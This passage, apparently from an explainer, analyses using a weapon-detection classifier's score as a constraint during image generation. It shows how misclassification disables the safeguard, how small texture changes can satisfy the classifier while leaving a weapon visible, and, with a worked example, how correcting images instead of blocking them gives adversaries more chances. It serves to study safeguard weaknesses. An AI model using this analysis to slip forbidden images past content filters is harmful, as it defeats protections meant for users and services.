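No known formula over pixels is zero exactly when a picture contains no weapon. To use projection or a barrier, a service would have to substitute the score $f$ of a classifier trained to detect weapons and require, for example, $f(x) \le 0.1$. Even a perfect guarantee would then ensure only that every picture scores 0.1 or less, and a picture with such a score could still contain a weapon.

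Gadginmath and colleagues tried this with CLIP scores and with neural network classifiers, and it failed several times. Some classifiers classified unsafe pictures as safe with high confidence, so the barrier condition was already satisfied and the method made no correction. A detection error that would let a picture past an ordinary filter therefore also disables the safeguard during sampling.

The method can also go wrong when the classifier correctly detects the weapon. It then looks for the smallest change that will make the classifier accept the picture. That change might remove the weapon, or it might only alter a few textures that the classifier relies on, leaving the weapon recognisable to a person. Either way, the picture ends up close to the border between accepted and rejected pictures, where classifiers are usually least reliable. The 5% miss rate that a service measured on ordinary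 pictures would no longer apply.

In the earlier example, an adversary's 1,000 attempts included 900 violations, of which the checker blocked 855 and missed 45. If the service used the same classifier to correct those 855 pictures instead of blocking them, and a tenth still showed a weapon, about 130 violations would reach the user instead of 45. Their share of the delivered pictures would fall from 31% to 13%, because most corrected pictures would be harmless. Correction is therefore more useful to honest users than blocking, but it gives an adversary who needs only one forbidden picture more chances to get it.

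A user who wants a dog in a box can sometimes avoid the classifier. If any dog will do, the user can supply a photograph of one and require the pixels in the box to match it, as in the window experiment. The constraint is then an equation, which a computer can verify exactly. But the user has to choose the dog, including its pose and lighting, before the model draws the rest. The constraint "contains no weapon" can't be replaced this way, because it applies to the whole picture and to every form a weapon can take.
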